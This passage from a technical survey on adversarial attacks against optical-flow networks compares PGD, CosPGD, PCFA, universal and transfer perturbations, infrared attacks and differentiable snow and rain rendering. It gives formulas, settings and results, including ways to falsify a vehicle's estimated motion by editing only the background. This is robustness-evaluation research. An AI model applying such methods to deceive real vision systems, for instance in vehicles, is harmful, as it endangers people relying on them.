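Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same sign step but separates the step size α from the budget. After each step, it projects the perturbation back into the allowed region. Under an L∞ bound, the projection clips every change to a magnitude of at most ε∞. For example, with ε∞ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and α = 0.01, a change of 0.03 grows to 0.04 and PGD clips it to 0.031. If the derivative changes sign in the next step, the change shrinks to 0.021. PGD can therefore keep improving a perturbation that has already reached its limit, for as many steps as the evaluator's compute allows.

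Under an L2 bound, the projection scales the whole perturbation. If its norm is 10 and the budget is 8.4, PGD multiplies every entry by 0.84. In both cases, PGD then clips the frames' colour values to the range from 0 to 1.

PGD is still a standard test. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses ten PGD steps with a bound of 10/256 to evaluate a defence. The attack changes only the first frame and drives the flow away from the ground truth, or from the clean prediction if there is no ground truth.

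When the clean prediction is the reference, an attack that starts from the unchanged frames has no gradient to determine its first step, because the distance between the two predictions is zero and the endpoint error has no derivative there. Starting from small random noise solves this, and many versions of PGD do so anyway.

### CosPGD and the weight of each pixel

PGD adds up the losses of all pixels and follows the gradient of the sum. It can therefore make progress by greatly changing the predictions at some pixels while barely changing others. SegPGD, an earlier attack on networks that assign a class to each pixel, counters this by weighting pixels according to whether their class is still correct. A flow vector can be wrong by any amount, so Agnihotri and colleagues replaced the binary weighting with a continuous weight based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two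 vectors.

In a targeted attack, CosPGD minimizes Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss at pixel i and

wᵢ = 1 − cos(softmax(f̌ᵢ), softmax(fᵗᵢ)).

Softmax turns a vector (u, v) into eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ) and eᵛ/(eᵘ + eᵛ), two positive numbers that add up to 1. Pixels that already resemble the target get a low weight, so the next step concentrates on the rest. An untargeted attack uses the cosine itself as the weight and maximizes the sum, so it concentrates on pixels that still resemble the ground truth. The attack starts from random noise and uses the same sign step and projection as PGD.

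Softmax was made for class scores and behaves oddly on flow vectors, because its output depends only on the difference between u and v. The table shows the weights the formula gives when the target is zero flow.

| Predicted vector | Distance from zero flow | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 100 pixels | 0.29 |
| (10, 0) | 10 pixels | 0.29 |
| (1, 0) | 1 pixel | 0.09 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 pixels | 0 |

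For horizontal motion, the weight stays nearly constant until the vector is only a few pixels long, then changes abruptly. A diagonal vector such as (5, 5) gets zero weight, although it is 7 pixels from the target. This may rarely matter in practice, because few vectors have exactly equal components, but the weight measures a pixel's progress less accurately than the idea behind it suggests.

The weighting did help in Agnihotri and colleagues' zero-flow attacks on RAFT, which used a bound of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The table compares the target distances, in pixels, of PGD and CosPGD.

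| Steps | KITTI: PGD | KITTI: CosPGD | Sintel clean: PGD | Sintel clean: CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

PGD and CosPGD perform about equally well for the first five steps. CosPGD then does better, and on Sintel it keeps improving after PGD stops. CosPGD is only slightly slower, taking 38 minutes for 40 steps on KITTI compared with 37 for PGD.

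The number of steps matters more than the weighting. Three steps of 0.01 can move a colour value almost to the bound, yet PGD's target distance on KITTI fell by another two thirds between step 3 and step 40. Most of this drop must have come from rearranging perturbations that were already close to the bound, which supports Schmalfuss and colleagues' objection to methods that stop at that point.

### PCFA and the penalty for overspending

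PCFA uses the L2 bound. Instead of projecting the perturbation back after each step, Schmalfuss and colleagues add a penalty to the loss and minimize

φ(δ, μ) = L(f̌, fᵗ) + μ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − ε₂√(2IC)).

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess, at a rate set by the weight μ. This makes the budget constraint part of an ordinary minimization problem.

The weight μ has to be large enough to keep the perturbation within the norm limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and each extra unit of norm lowers the loss by 3. With μ = 2, each unit over the limit adds a penalty of only 2, so exceeding the limit still lowers the total objective. With μ = 4, the added penalty outweighs the reduction in loss, and the minimum lies exactly at a norm of 2. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight is enough to enforce the constraint.

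A smooth penalty, such as μ times the squared excess, adds almost nothing for a very small excess. In the same example with μ = 4, its minimum lies at 2.375. Raising μ moves the minimum closer to 2 but never exactly to 2, which is why smooth penalties usually require a series of optimizations with increasing weights. Schmalfuss and colleagues avoid this series, but their function has a kink at the edge of the budget. Their code compares the squared norm with the squared budget. This sets the same limit, and the squared norm has a derivative at δ = 0, where the attack begins, while the plain norm does not.

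The evaluator has to choose μ by hand. The table lists the weights that Schmalfuss and colleagues used for zero-flow attacks with the AEE loss, and the size of each budget for a 1242 × 375 colour pair.

| ε₂ | Total norm | Root-mean-square change, in levels of 255 | Weight μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 | 0.26 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.005 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 500,000 |
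| 0.01 | 17 | 2.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 13 | 50,000 |

Smaller budgets get larger weights, roughly in inverse proportion. The smallest budget allows a root-mean-square change of about an eighth of a colour level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the attacked frames would erase a uniform change of this size. The attack instead passes fractional colour values straight to the network. This is legitimate in a worst-case test, but the perturbation might be lost if the frames were saved as images.

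### L-BFGS and the colour range

Schmalfuss and colleagues minimize φ with L-BFGS, which uses the function's slope and an estimate of its curvature. Gradient descent moves straight downhill, so in a long, narrow valley it zigzags between the walls and makes little progress along the floor. L-BFGS can use the curvature to take short steps across the valley and long steps along it. It estimates the curvature from the changes in position and gradient over its last few steps, because a full table of second derivatives for 2.8 million colour values would have nearly 8 trillion entries.

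L-BFGS is meant for smooth functions, and the exact penalty has a kink. Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge the risk but report that L-BFGS worked well in practice. They take 20 steps per frame pair, and each step needs 10 backward passes, for a total of 200. I-FGSM needs only one backward pass per step.

The perturbed frame's colour values must also stay between 0 and 1. The simple option is clipping, which adds the perturbation and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. But once a value is beyond the limit, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped frame, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero and the optimizer gets no signal to bring it back.

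The alternative is a change of variables, which Schmalfuss and colleagues took from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted number w for each colour value, and the perturbation follows from

δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x.

The altered value x + δ equals ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so it never needs clipping. A colour value of 0.9 corresponds to w ≈ 1.10. Raising w to 1.5 gives 0.953, and raising it to 3 gives 0.998.

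The transformation also makes colour values near 0 or 1 move less. A small step in w changes a colour value v by 2v(1 − v) times that step, so a mid-grey value moves about 25 times as far as one at 0.99. A pure white value would need an infinite w, so the attack has to start it slightly below 1. In PCFA, the change of variables works only if each frame has its own perturbation, so attacks with a joint perturbation have to use clipping.

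### Comparing losses and colour constraints

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared three losses: the average endpoint error, the mean squared error and the cosine similarity between predicted and target vectors. They attacked RAFT on the KITTI test frames with ε₂ = 0.005, using both ways of keeping colours valid. The table lists the target distances and robustness scores for these attacks, all in pixels.

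| Loss | Colour range | Zero flow: target distance | Zero flow: robustness score | Negative flow: target distance | Negative flow: robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEE | change of variables | 3.54 | 29.31 | 18.84 | 47.99 |
| AEE | clipping | 3.76 | 29.12 | 22.48 | 44.11 |
| Squared error | change of variables | 7.46 | 25.88 | 34.82 | 31.94 |
| Squared error | clipping | 10.51 | 22.96 | 38.57 | 29.09 |
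| Cosine | change of variables | 32.37 | 0.00 | 86.00 | 40.19 |
| Cosine | clipping | 32.37 | 0.00 | 129.44 | 81.35 |

The AEE loss came closest to both targets, partly because the distance to the target is itself an AEE, so the attack minimized the quantity used to judge it. The squared error also gives more weight to pixels whose flow is far from the target. If the flow at one pixel is 100 pixels from its target and the flow at another is 2 pixels away, moving either 1 pixel closer lowers the sum of endpoint errors by 1. The sum of squared errors falls by 199 for the first and 3 for the second, so the optimizer mainly reduces the error in the fastest parts of the scene.

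The AEE loss has a theoretical weakness because it has no derivative at a pixel whose predicted flow exactly matches the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues rarely had trouble with this, because a small perturbation budget seldom allows an exact match.

The cosine loss made no progress towards zero flow. It divides the inner product of the predicted and target vectors by the product of their lengths. A zero target has no direction, and the formula becomes 0/0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent an error, which makes the result and its gradient 0 for every prediction. The perturbation therefore stays at its starting value, and RAFT's flow does not change. CosPGD avoids this failure because softmax turns the zero vector into (0.5, 0.5), which has a direction.

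The negative-flow target has a direction, but the cosine is still a poor objective because it ignores length. If the target is (−10, 0), the predictions (−1, 0) and (−300, 0) both have a cosine of 1. The attack also starts with every vector pointing exactly away from its target, where the cosine is −1 and its derivative is zero. Turning (10, 0) into (10, 0.1) raises the cosine only to −0.99995. The optimizer did leave this point, perhaps through rounding errors, but with clipping the predicted flow ended 129.44 pixels from the target, twice its starting distance.

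Schmalfuss and colleagues treat that run as a failure to converge. It did fail as a targeted attack, but it also produced the highest robustness score in the table, 81.35 pixels, compared with 47.99 for the configuration they chose. In a worst-case test, any perturbation within the budget counts, even if it misses the optimizer's target. If this one stayed within its budget, RAFT's worst case on these frames is considerably worse than the result from the chosen configuration.

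Schrodi and colleagues had also found that an L2 loss did more damage than a cosine or L1 loss in untargeted I-FGSM attacks. Schmalfuss and colleagues' statement that all earlier flow attacks used the cosine is true of Ranjan and colleagues' patch but not of these global attacks.

The advantage of the change of variables is less certain. With the AEE loss, it brought the prediction closer to the target than clipping did by only 0.22 pixels for zero flow and by 3.64 pixels for negative flow. Better tuning of the penalty weight μ might have closed much of the larger gap. When Schmalfuss and colleagues repeated the negative-flow attack with the AEE loss and clipping in another experiment, the prediction ended 19.86 pixels from the target instead of 22.48. The only listed difference in set-up is that μ was 1,000,000 instead of 500,000.

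### PCFA against I-FGSM at five budgets

Schmalfuss and colleagues then compared PCFA with I-FGSM on FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net, RAFT and GMA. They used the KITTI test frames, a zero-flow target and the five budgets from 0.0005 to 0.05. PCFA brought the predicted flow closer to zero than I-FGSM did on every network at every budget. The smallest perturbations hardly reduced the distance to the target, while the largest removed almost all the predicted motion.

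Part of PCFA's advantage comes from the choice of norm. I-FGSM ran until its perturbation reached the given L2 norm, but each sign step still changed every value by the same amount, as it would under an L∞ bound. PCFA could make larger changes to the colour values that mattered most to the attack.

PCFA also used far more computation than I-FGSM, with 200 backward passes per frame pair against 10 to 25 (one per step). Agnihotri and colleagues showed how much even a simple method can gain from extra steps. The comparison establishes that PCFA is stronger than I-FGSM as evaluators usually run it. Measuring how much of this advantage comes from L-BFGS and the penalty would require running PGD with an L2 projection and 200 passes as well.

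From ε₂ = 0.01 upwards, I-FGSM and PCFA had similar robustness scores, meaning they changed the flow by about the same amount, although I-FGSM stayed farther from the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM had pushed the flow away from the clean prediction without steering it towards zero. At these budgets, PCFA had already changed the flow by nearly as much as a zero-flow attack can, so its advantage shows only in the target distance.

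### A puzzling tie between CosPGD and PCFA

Agnihotri and colleagues compared CosPGD with PCFA in their appendix. They ran both as L2-bounded attacks with 20 steps and the change of variables, using Schmalfuss and colleagues' settings, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives the mean target distances in pixels on KITTI with a zero-flow target.

| | CosPGD | PCFA |
|---|---|---|
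| RAFT | 29.09 | 29.17 |
| GMA | 28.69 | 28.67 |
| PWC-Net | 19.13 | 18.96 |
| SpyNet | 9.00 | 9.01 |

The differences are tiny, and the results for negative flow and Sintel are similarly close. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the two attacks perform comparably.

But neither attack had much effect in this test. PCFA moved RAFT's flow by 3.63 pixels and left it 29.17 pixels from the target, whereas Schmalfuss and colleagues reported nearly the reverse, 29.31 and 3.54 pixels. On Sintel's final pass, both attacks moved RAFT's flow by about half a pixel. The L∞ version of CosPGD, with its larger budget, brought RAFT to within 6.5 pixels of zero flow on KITTI after the same number of steps, so the network itself was not unusually resistant.

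The cause is unclear. For RAFT, GMA and PWC-Net, the distances are close to those that Schmalfuss and colleagues obtained with universal perturbations (28.88, 28.49 and 19.13 pixels), which are much weaker because a single pattern has to work on many frame pairs. The comparison may have used universal perturbations by mistake. However, Agnihotri and colleagues describe making a perturbation for each image, and SpyNet's 9.01 pixels do not match the universal result of 14.57. Both attacks left most of the motion intact, so their tie is weak evidence of which is stronger when working properly. CosPGD's lead over PGD is better supported under the L∞ bound, where both attacks removed most of the predicted motion.

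## Perturbations shared between frames, scenes and networks

To use a frame-specific perturbation, an attacker has to read both frames, run the optimizer against the network's weights and replace the frames before the network processes them. Schmalfuss and colleagues also tested perturbations that require less access. A joint perturbation adds the same pattern to both frames of a pair. A universal perturbation works on many frame pairs, including pairs the attacker has never seen. A perturbation can be both joint and universal.

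In a video, every frame belongs to two pairs, as the second frame of one and the first frame of the next. Most of these attacks would therefore need two different versions of the same frame. This works in a test, where the evaluator feeds the network one pair at a time, but a camera delivers only one version. Only a perturbation that is both joint and universal fits a continuous video, because it adds the same pattern to every frame. The attacker must be able to alter the image stream but does not have to read it first.

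### Optimizing one pattern for many pairs

For K frame pairs, a universal attack has to solve

minimize (1/K) Σₖ L(f̌ₖ, fₖᵗ) over δ₁ and δ₂,

with the same perturbation budget as before. A joint attack adds the condition δ₁ = δ₂, which halves the number of variables. For a pair of KITTI frames, that leaves about 1.4 million.

Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized their universal perturbations on minibatches of four frame pairs, taking one L-BFGS step per minibatch for 25 epochs. KITTI has 200 test pairs, so this makes 50 steps per epoch and 1,250 in total. Each pair contributes to 25 steps, compared with 20 for a frame-specific perturbation, so the two kinds of attack use a similar amount of computation per pair.

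The table lists the target distances in pixels on KITTI for a zero-flow target and ε₂ = 0.005. All four attacks use clipping to keep colours valid, because the change of variables cannot be used with joint perturbations.

| | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-specific, separate | 3.22 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| Frame-specific, joint | 4.16 | 5.84 | 3.82 | 5.35 | 4.78 |
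| Universal, separate | 22.03 | 14.57 | 19.13 | 28.88 | 28.49 |
| Universal, joint | 20.49 | 14.19 | 18.99 | 28.53 | 27.17 |

Using the same pattern for both frames weakens the attack only slightly, while using one for all scenes removes most of its effect. Frame-specific perturbations removed 88% of RAFT's mean clean flow of 32.37 pixels when each frame had its own pattern and 83% when the two frames shared one. Universal perturbations removed only 11% and 12%, respectively. They barely shortened SpyNet's flow, since its clean length is at most about 14.3 pixels according to Agnihotri and colleagues' figures.

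For this comparison, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized and tested the universal perturbations on the same 200 frame pairs, so unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the perturbations' weakness. Apparently, either no single faint pattern can disturb the matching in all the pairs at once, or L-BFGS did not find one.

### Why joint perturbations win once they are universal

A joint perturbation is a pair of separate perturbations that happen to be equal, so the best separate pair cannot be worse than the best joint perturbation. Yet among the universal perturbations, the joint version came closer to the target on all five networks, by 0.14 pixels (PWC-Net) to 1.54 pixels (FlowNet2). The same happened with PWC-Net's frame-specific perturbations. In each of these cases, the optimizer must have missed a better separate pair.

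Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest a reason but did not test it. Each step adapts the perturbation to only four pairs, so it may overfit to them. A joint pattern has to work on both frames, which may make it more general. Since the training and test pairs were identical here, the perturbation would have to be overfitting to the latest minibatches, with each step partly undoing the progress of earlier ones.

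They also considered whether joint perturbations might have an advantage because the target was zero motion, since a pattern that stays in the same place in both frames looks like a motionless surface. They repeated the experiment with the negative-flow target, and the joint version again did better on all five networks. For RAFT, the distances were 60.15 pixels for joint and 61.04 for separate perturbations. They concluded that the advantage does not depend on the target.

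This check is weaker than it seems, because zero flow lies halfway between the clean flow and its negative. If an attack shortens the vector (10, 0) to (8, 0), the prediction moves 2 pixels closer to both (0, 0) and (−10, 0). A static pattern that only shortens the flow would therefore move the prediction toward both targets. A target with the same sideways motion everywhere would be a better test, since a static pattern should not help produce it.

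### Perturbing only certain objects

An evaluator can also restrict the attack to part of the image. Koren, Talker and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, used two masks based on KITTI's object labels, one for the pixels that the attack may alter and one for the pixels whose flow it should change. They altered only the first frame of each pair because the second has no labels.

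Their attack maximizes

(mean change of flow on the target) − α · (mean change of flow elsewhere),

where the second part, the consistency term, keeps the rest of the flow field looking normal. The weight α controls how much this matters. They attacked the flow of vehicles in three settings: changing the whole image, changing only the vehicles, or changing only the pixels labelled "nature". The average change per colour value was 0.004, about one level on a scale of 0 to 255. If the attack may alter only a tenth of the image, the same average allows about ten levels there, so a local perturbation is easier to see.

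The nature setting matters most for the question of what an attacker needs access to. Koren and colleagues substantially changed the estimated motion of vehicles without altering any vehicle pixels. An attacker who can edit only the background may therefore still falsify the estimated motion of a car in front of it.

When the attack could change the whole image, the consistency term reduced the unwanted changes elsewhere by 60% on average over five networks. It also made the change on the vehicles 60% larger. This is odd, because adding a second goal should not improve results on the first if the optimizer already works well. Koren and colleagues interpret the term as a regularizer that steers the attack towards more efficient perturbations. When they varied α from 0.01 to 100, the effect on vehicles first rose and then fell. But most of their attacks used only about two I-FGSM steps, so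 the attack without the term was probably far from optimal, and the 60% gain on vehicles may shrink or vanish with more steps.

The lower damage elsewhere is useful to an attacker. Koren and colleagues fed the attacked flow into a system that estimates time to collision, and scored how detectable each attack was under several detection methods. At the same detection score, consistent attacks distorted the time estimates up to three times as much as ordinary ones.

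### Transfer between networks

Schmalfuss and colleagues also used joint universal perturbations, again at ε₂ = 0.005, to test black-box attacks. They optimized one perturbation for each network on the training frames, then applied each to all five networks on the unseen test frames. The columns below show the network used for optimization, and the rows show the network tested. The values are robustness scores in pixels.

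| KITTI | SpyNet | PWC-Net | FlowNet2 | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 2.25 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| PWC-Net | 2.19 | 2.99 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.69 | 2.22 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| RAFT | 1.87 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 3.52 | 3.19 |
| GMA | 2.14 | 2.97 | 3.12 | 3.95 | 3.81 |

| Sintel final | SpyNet | PWC-Net | FlowNet2 | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 2.05 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
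| PWC-Net | 2.25 | 3.38 | 2.28 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.11 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| RAFT | 6.79 | 6.86 | 7.78 | 8.44 | 8.18 |
| GMA | 5.72 | 5.79 | 6.77 | 7.28 | 7.22 |

On KITTI, SpyNet's perturbation shifts every network's predicted flow by about 1.9 to 2.7 pixels. RAFT's perturbation shifts GMA's prediction by 3.95 pixels, slightly more than GMA's own perturbation does, but SpyNet's by only 0.46. GMA is built on RAFT, so the two probably share many weaknesses. Similarly, Koren and colleagues found that frame-specific perturbations for HD3 and PPAC, which have largely the same architecture, strongly affected the other network.

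Schmalfuss and colleagues link these differences to how the patterns look. The perturbations for RAFT and GMA have a fine structure that hardly affects the other networks. In their view, networks whose perturbations transfer well rely on more general and robust image features. They base this interpretation on a few images and did not test it, for example by blurring the fine patterns.

On Sintel, the size of the change in flow depends much more on the network being tested than on the network used to optimize the perturbation. RAFT's flow changes by 6.79 to 8.44 pixels under all five perturbations, while SpyNet's never changes by more than 2.05. An attacker without RAFT's weights could optimize a perturbation on any of the other four networks and still get at least 80% of the effect of RAFT's own. The experiment did not include random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of RAFT's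 change comes from the optimization and how much from a general sensitivity to faint static patterns.

Neither table covers transfer between datasets. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues' code page, their software can test a perturbation only on the dataset it came from. There is evidence of transfer between datasets in stereo matching, a related task in which a network recovers depth by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras. Wong and co-authors (2021) made universal perturbations that also worked on different architectures trained on different datasets. These perturbations raised the share of wrong estimates from 1% to as much as 87%.

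### Do flow networks resist universal attacks?

Schrodi and colleagues concluded that a perturbation alone does little harm to optical flow, and that the damage comes from combining it with the image pair it was made for. They adapted Ranjan and colleagues' patch training to optimize a universal perturbation of the whole image, with five I-FGSM steps of 0.002. They allowed maximum changes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 per colour value and measured the error against ground truth on KITTI 2015. The error rose severely only at the larger bounds, where the perturbation is plainly visible.

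They did find exceptions at the 0.02 bound, where the flow deteriorated more in images with dark, uniform areas such as shadows, or when the camera moved fast. The patterns for PWC-Net and their deepened FlowNetC also contained visible repetitions, as the adversarial patches did. Such a pattern can plausibly dominate the matching in a dark area with little texture.

Schmalfuss and colleagues' results look worse even though their perturbation budget was smaller. Their root-mean-square change was 0.005, while even Schrodi and colleagues' smallest bound allowed changes of up to 0.02. The optimizer is a more likely cause, since a few sign steps may not have made full use of the larger budget.

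The choice of metric explains another part. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far the prediction moved, whereas Schrodi and colleagues measured its error. Suppose a predicted vector is 5 pixels too long, and an attack shifts it sideways by 3.5 pixels. The robustness score is 3.5 pixels, but the error rises only from 5 to 6.1 pixels.

On KITTI, the two sets of results otherwise agree fairly well, since making the perturbation universal removed most of its effect in both studies. The code page lists a robustness score of 27.75 pixels for RAFT under frame-specific perturbations (the earlier comparison of losses gave 29.31). The universal perturbation reached 3.52 pixels, or 13% of the score on the code page. For the other four networks, it reached between 15% and 23% of the frame-specific score.

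The dataset makes a larger difference. Schrodi and colleagues tested universal attacks only on KITTI. On Sintel, the universal perturbation reached 44% of the frame-specific score for RAFT and 32% for GMA, but 20% or less for FlowNet2, SpyNet and PWC-Net. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable for KITTI but too general for flow networks as a whole.

Attackers can also disrupt optical-flow networks without access to the image stream. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the output of RAFT and PWC-Net by mounting flickering infrared lights on a moving object. They needed the networks' outputs to prepare the attack but did not need access to the image stream while it ran, so securing the stream does not protect against changes to the scene.

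## Rendering snow, rain and fog consistently across two frames

A snowflake in front of the camera usually appears in both frames of a pair, at different positions. The distance between these positions depends on how far the flake falls, how far it is from the camera, and how the camera moves. Adding weather to each image separately doesn't account for any of these factors.

Snow added to a pair of frames has to move realistically between them. Otherwise, if a network fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the snow or its impossible motion caused the failure. If the evaluator scatters a different set of white dots over each frame, the dots have no matches and act more like coarse noise than snow. Pasting the same dots into both frames makes them stand still, like dirt on the lens. Shifting every dot down by 10 pixels makes the snow move, but a flake at arm's length then moves as far in the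 image as one at the end of the street. The dots also never pass behind a lamp post, and they don't shift with the street when the camera turns.

In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) built a renderer that places weather particles in the three-dimensional scene and draws them into both frames. Its output depends smoothly on each particle's position and appearance, so an optimizer can adjust the particles to disrupt a network's flow estimates.

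Earlier weather attacks targeted image classifiers, object detectors, pose estimators and steering systems. They altered one image at a time, so they did not need to keep the weather consistent across frames. Of the eight that Schmalfuss and colleagues list, none has this consistency, and only one, a haze attack, accounts for the depth of the scene.

Three renderers built for ordinary testing account for depth and keep the weather consistent over time, but they provide no gradient from the finished image back to the particles, so a gradient-based attack cannot use them. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) uses physical models to add rain, from light rain of 5 mm per hour to storms of more than 300 mm per hour. *Rain Rendering for Evaluating and Improving Robustness to Bad Weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2021) uses a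 particle simulator for the drops, and participants in a user study judged its rain up to 73% more realistic than earlier work. Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2019) rendered snow for a moving car, for example at 50 km/h with flakes falling at 1 m/s in a crosswind.

### Placing the particles

The renderer needs three things besides the two frames. A depth map D gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. The camera poses T₁ and T₂ give the camera's position and orientation in each frame. The projection matrix P converts a point in space into a pixel position. Sintel supplies all of this for its training scenes, which is one reason Schmalfuss and colleagues worked mainly with that dataset.

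According to the renderer's code page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces as *Distracting Downpour*, the program finds starting positions for flakes by drawing random points in a three-dimensional box and rejecting any that are invisible in both frames. It therefore keeps flakes that are out of view in the first frame but fall into view by the second. Because the points are spread evenly through space, distant flakes far outnumber near ones. If the visible region were a pyramid with the camera at its tip, seven eighths of the flakes would be in the farther half of the depth range.

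Each particle then gets a template B, a small flat greyscale picture, which the program picks at random from a library and rotates by a random angle. Three adjustments follow:

- The program shrinks the template with distance. The paper describes this as scaling by inverse depth, while the code page mentions an exponential decay with an adjustable rate.
- It sets a value θ, which the paper calls transparency, although a higher value makes the particle more opaque. For most weather types, θ is highest at a depth of 2 scene units and lower for nearer and farther particles.
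- It blurs the template with a small disc, which imitates a lens that is out of focus.

Rain and sparks also need motion blur, because a fast particle leaves a streak while the shutter is open. The renderer replaces each particle with K copies evenly spaced along its 3D path, gives each copy 1/K of the particle's opacity, and draws them separately. The streak's length and direction in the image therefore depend on the viewing angle and distance, which they would not if the renderer smeared the particle across the image.

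### Projecting a particle into both frames

Let p₁ be a particle's starting position and m its motion between the frames. The renderer calculates its position in the two images as

p₁ᴵ = P(p₁ + δp₁),

p₂ᴵ = P(T_rel(p₁ + δp₁) + m + δp₂), with T_rel = T₂T₁⁻¹.

T_rel converts the first camera's coordinates into the second camera's. The offsets δp₁ and δp₂ are zero in random weather, and an attack can adjust them. Changing δp₁ shifts the particle in both frames, while changing δp₂ shifts it only in the second. The formula adds the motion m after the conversion, so m must be expressed in the second camera's axes. For example, if the camera looks straight down, falling snow moves away from the lens, not towards the bottom of the image.

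The numbers in this example are invented. A camera produces frames of 1024 × 436 pixels, with the centre at column 512 and row 218. A point at (X, Y, Z), with Y pointing down and Z pointing away from the camera, appears at column 512 + 800X/Z and row 218 + 800Y/Z. Between the frames, the camera moves forward 0.8 units and every flake falls 0.2 units. The table compares a near flake and a far one that start at the same pixel.

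| | Near flake | Far flake |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the first camera | (0.5, −0.4, 4) | (2.5, −2, 20) |
| Pixel in the first frame | (612, 138) | (612, 138) |
| Position from the second camera, before falling | (0.5, −0.4, 3.2) | (2.5, −2, 19.2) |
| Position from the second camera, after falling | (0.5, −0.2, 3.2) | (2.5, −1.8, 19.2) |
| Pixel in the second frame | (637, 168) | (616.2, 143) |
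| Displacement in pixels | (25, 30) | (4.2, 5) |

Both flakes fall equally far in space, but the near one moves about six times as far in the image. If the camera stood still, the displacements would be (0, 40) and (0, 8). The camera's forward motion shifts both flakes away from the image centre, here to the right and up, which offsets part of the fall.

The far flake ends up between two columns, at 616.2. The renderer uses bilinear interpolation, which divides the template's brightness among neighbouring pixels. A speck one pixel wide at this position would contribute 83% of its brightness to column 616 and 17% to column 617. Moving it right by a tenth of a pixel changes these shares to 73% and 27%. This smooth change makes the image differentiable with respect to the particle's position. Rounding to whole pixels would remove the gradient, because a shift of a tenth of a pixel would usually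 leave the image unchanged.

### Hiding particles behind objects

The renderer then compares each particle's depth d with the depth D of the scene at the pixels that the template covers. A simple test would draw the particle if d is smaller than D and leave it out otherwise. This test has the same problem as rounding, since moving a particle slightly forwards or backwards nearly always leaves the result unchanged. Schmalfuss and colleagues replace the test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

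V_t = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d_t − D_t))), for frames t = 1 and 2.

The visibility V is close to 1 for a particle well in front of the surface, close to 0 for one well behind it, and exactly 0.5 at the surface. The renderer multiplies the template by V at each pixel, so an object's edge can hide half a snowflake.

β sets how abrupt the transition is. Schmalfuss and colleagues use β = 250 to produce images and β = 30 to compute gradients. If the near flake from the example, at a depth of 3.2 in the second frame, is just behind a post at a depth of 3.1, its visibility with β = 250 is about 10⁻¹¹. Moving it forward by 0.01 units makes no noticeable difference, so an optimizer would have no useful gradient for bringing the flake out from behind the post. With β = 30, the visibility is 0.047 and increases by more than 0.01 for the same movement, but the flake is faintly visible through the post.

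The example commands on the code page turn on the differentiable depth test only for attacks with fog, a detail the paper leaves out. For snow, rain and sparks, the optimizer presumably gets gradients from the particles' positions in the image but not from their passing behind objects.

### Blending particles with the image

The last step colours the pixels. Let γ be a particle's colour and I the image, with c standing for the red, green or blue channel. Additive blending sums the contributions of all particles j:

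I_c ← I_c + Σⱼ γ_cʲ θʲ Bʲ.

It works like shining a small coloured lamp onto the picture, so it can only brighten. Alpha blending first removes some of the background and then adds the particle, which makes the particle look more solid:

I_c ← I_c (1 − Σⱼ θʲ Bʲ) + Σⱼ γ_cʲ θʲ Bʲ.

A white flake (γ = 1) with θB = 0.5 on a background of brightness 0.4 gives 0.9 under additive blending and 0.7 under alpha blending. On a background of brightness 0.8, alpha blending gives 0.9, but additive blending gives 1.3, which is beyond the valid range. A black particle has no effect under additive blending and darkens the image under alpha blending. Both formulas are linear in a particle's colour and in its opacity, so the gradients for γ and θ are simple to compute.

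Standard alpha blending draws particles one at a time from back to front, and the result depends on the order. Suppose a white flake and a black one, each with an opacity of 0.5, overlap on a background of brightness 0.4. The result is 0.6 with the white flake in front and 0.35 with the black one in front. Sorting thousands of particles takes time, and the colour jumps when two of them swap places. The formula above, which Houman Meshkin proposed in 2007 for computer games, gives 0.5 in either order, so the renderer can process all particles in parallel. Avoiding colour jumps should also help an optimizer, although Schmalfuss and colleagues mention only the parallel processing.

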